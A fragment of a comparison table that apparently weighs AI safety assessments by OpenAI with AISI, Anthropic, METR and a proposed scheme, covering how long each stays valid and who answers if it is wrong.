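| Valid until when? | No stated period | No expiry date | No expiry date | A fixed date, or earlier if the model or its use changes |
| Who answers if it is wrong? | OpenAI for the release; AISI gives no warranty | Anthropic | Anthropic for its models; METR risks its reputation | The developer, and the assessor if it was careless |
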